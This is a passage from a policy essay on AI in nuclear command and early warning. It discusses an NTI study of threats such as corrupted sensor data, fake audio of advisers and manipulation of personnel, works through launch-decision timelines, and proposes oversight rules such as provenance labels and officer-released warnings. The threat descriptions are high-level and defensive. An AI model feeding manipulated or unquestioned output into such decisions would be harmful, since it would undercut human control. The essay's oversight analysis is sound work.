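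Saalman argues that governments should compare specific AI functions, because information about them is more evenly available than information about policy. That seems a sensible basis for talks. However, much of her evidence on systems comes from industry reports that a radar or missile uses AI, which do not show how a nuclear command uses its output.

### When the decision is human and the information is wrong

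In November 2025, Shaw and colleagues published a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative that began from a concern about all such promises to keep a human in the loop. The organisation's science and technology advisers had worried that this might be necessary but insufficient, because AI and other technologies could make the human's information unreliable. The study did not test this concern.

The researchers then asked 32 senior specialists in nuclear security and technology six questions about risks, opportunities, neglected issues and possible remedies. The study describes the range of answers but does not claim a consensus or, for most views, give the number of people who held them. It is therefore useful for identifying ways human control could fail, but not for estimating how often those failures would occur.

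Several interviewees feared "good decisions based on bad information". An adversary might corrupt data, blind selected sensors or send a leader false audio of a trusted adviser. The adversary might want to provoke a mistaken launch, or to make the leader doubt a real attack or the loyalty of the forces that would respond.

A briefing can mislead a president even when no adversary is trying to deceive anyone. One interviewee pointed out that a language model can instantly produce a detailed, polished report, and that a president might assume officers had already weighed its contents. A president could easily make that mistake when choosing from prepared options under extreme time pressure, perhaps without ever having practised such a decision.

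The people in the chain can also become targets. Shaw and colleagues describe how an adversary could use commercial data from phones and social media to identify nuclear personnel, then distract or manipulate many of them at once. Shirley Ann Jackson, a physicist they interviewed, suggested creating "digital avatars", fictitious officers whose online profiles would attract such attacks and give early notice of them. This would help only against attackers who relied on the data containing the decoys.

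Interviewees frequently named better warning as an opportunity, since more sensors and faster analysis could reduce false alarms, so the study is not a case against AI in early warning. Their concern supports a broader test of human control, in which the leader would need reliable evidence and a way to question it, as well as being the one who gives the order.

### Where two saved minutes would go

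Vaddi suggested that faster detection might give a president more time to decide. That depends on which part of the process becomes faster and who gets the minutes saved.

For a land-based missile, Marsh allowed a 30-minute flight, up to 9.5 minutes for radar confirmation and a realistic six minutes to carry out a launch. Her figures leave out most of the conferring, for which six minutes is a reasonable allowance, judging by the threat assessment conference of November 1979. If the conference began only after radar confirmation, the president would have

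$$30 - 9.5 - 6 - 6 = 8.5 \text{ minutes}$$

This is close to Blair's estimate of about six minutes after a one-minute briefing. In practice, officers would probably start conferring while they waited for the radar, which would leave the president more time.

Software cannot shorten every stage. A satellite report that arrives a minute sooner gives earlier notice but does not make radar confirmation come sooner. Most of the time saved would have to come from the conference, for example if software determined within seconds whether anyone was running an exercise.

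Suppose AI cuts the conference from six minutes to four. The table shows three ways to use the two minutes saved, with times in minutes after the enemy's launch.

| Use of the two minutes | President gets the assessment | Time to decide | Latest order | Missiles leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 15.5 | 8.5 | 24 | 30 |
| More time for the president | 13.5 | 10.5 | 24 | 30 |
| Another sensor check | 15.5 | 8.5 | 24 | 30 |
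| A faster launch procedure | 13.5 | 8.5 | 22 | 28 |

Giving the president the minutes saved by faster analysis increases the time to decide by about a quarter. The extra time improves the evidence only if someone uses it to find out more.

Another sensor check can change the evidence a great deal. In the earlier crisis example, an alarm from two sensors that sometimes fail together was real about 91% of the time. Suppose a second radar, farther along the missile's path, confirms 99% of real attacks and wrongly confirms 10% of false alarms. If it confirms this one, then

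$$P(\text{real}) = \frac{0.91 \times 0.99}{0.91 \times 0.99 + 0.09 \times 0.10} \approx 0.99$$

If the radar does not detect the missile, the chance that the attack is real falls to about 10%. A president who required 99% certainty would learn more from this check than from two extra minutes with the old evidence. But the radar must be able to observe the missile in time, and its errors must not share a cause with those of the first two sensors.

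In the last row, the president gets neither more time nor more evidence. Planners might still choose this option because it leaves a margin if the warheads arrive sooner than expected. But officers have two minutes less to discover that the alarm is false. Those two minutes are valuable because officers needed only a few minutes to identify the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

Military organisations may be inclined to use the time saved by faster analysis to launch sooner. The Federation of American Scientists' report contrasts the Pentagon's "AI-First" strategy of January 2026, which treats adoption as a race, with a roundtable participant's argument that delay can calm a crisis. Diplomats can use a delay to contact the other side. The report recommends against designing systems that automatically shorten deliberation. Inspectors could check for this in exercises by recording when the assessment,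 the briefing and the order occurred. If orders went out earlier after new software was introduced but leaders had no more time to decide, the time saved would have gone into launching sooner.

Saving two minutes would probably make no difference for a missile from a nearby submarine. Radar confirmation in 5.5 minutes, a six-minute conference and Marsh's fastest launch procedure take 14.5 minutes in total, and the missile would arrive in 12. Cutting the total to 12.5 minutes would still leave the president no time to decide. Officers could shorten the conference further or alert the president before the radar reported, but both would mean deciding with fewer checks. A government that did not plan to launch on warning would gain far more time than any software could save.

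### Rules for presenting and checking AI output

Putting a person in the chain does little good if they cannot see where the evidence came from or cannot refuse to endorse it. Several concrete rules could help, though some have clearer backers than others.

The Defense Innovation Unit already asks that its planned fusion engine attach provenance to every output. According to ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, Section 6602 of a defence-authorisation act requires US intelligence agencies to track AI performance, including documentation of limitations, data provenance and continuing tests. Evaluators can use this documentation months before a crisis, and a provenance label on each alert would help the officer who receives it. To test the label, exercise staff could feed the system three reports from one satellite and ask officers how many independent sources they had. If they answered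 three, the display would need changing.

**Limits on automated forwarding.** After June 1980, NORAD adopted a version of this rule that required its commander to release all outgoing warnings. The advice against automatically shortening deliberation also supports the rule, although the Defense Innovation Unit wants its engine to support automated workflows as well. Engineers could send a test alert through an isolated copy of the system and confirm that it stopped until an officer released it. They could also check records of release times, since an officer who releases every alert within a second is probably not reading them. Because the rule delays alerts, it could exempt those that lead only to reversible steps such as starting bomber engines.

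**Independent testing.** The Federation of American Scientists' report calls for tests specific to each nuclear use, because models can be very good at one task and unexpectedly poor at another. Evaluators would measure false alarms, resistance to manipulation, changes in performance over time and how well people and AI work together. Shaw and colleagues add that simulated attack data need their own standards. They also suggest that several distinct models could vote on a warning, although models trained on the same simulations might share their errors.

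Saltini goes further and proposes a moratorium on putting high-risk models, including large language models, into nuclear command systems. A scoring system would identify the high-risk models. A moratorium is easier to apply than a limit on error rates that nobody can measure, but it could also exclude models that are good at finding faults.

Congress has started to require some oversight of military AI. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 includes a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models, according to LawAI. To show that tests were independent, a command would need evaluators who answered neither to it nor to the contractor, test cases that developers had never seen, and a new test after each significant update.

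**Recorded dissent.** No organisation appears to have proposed a formal record of disagreement with AI in missile warning. Under such a system, an officer who doubted the software's score would enter a short reason, which the next command post would receive with the score. The closest published parallels are the Federation's call for "auditable lines of accountability" and the separate channel through which a Russian duty officer can reportedly challenge an automated warning. Inspectors could compare the objections entered during exercises with those that reached the commander. If officers entered no objections in hundreds of exercises, they might be afraid to object.

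**A right to say the data are insufficient.** This rule also seems to have no formal sponsor. It would let officers answer "insufficient data" as well as NORAD's "high confidence" and "low confidence". A frightened president may hear a low-confidence warning as a weak "yes", whereas "insufficient data" would make clear that nobody knows whether an attack is under way. Exercise staff could disable a radar and see whether crews gave this answer, and whether their superiors then marked them down for it. Some officers might overuse it because nobody could prove them wrong, so they should have to name the missing observation and estimate when it could arrive. From that estimate, the president would also know how long it might be useful to wait.

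Provenance and forwarding limits are probably the best rules to adopt first, since inspectors can check both by testing the equipment. Recorded dissent and the right to report insufficient data depend more on commanders. If Blair was right that crews were dismissed for cancelling alarms too slowly, officers would need protection from punishment before they could safely do either.

No nuclear power is likely to let a foreign government inspect its software to verify these rules. The foreign government could still ask about details the 2024 statement does not cover, such as whether an officer must release each warning and whether leaders can see which sensors produced it. The answers might be false, but they would give the two governments something specific to discuss if one later received a warning it could not explain.
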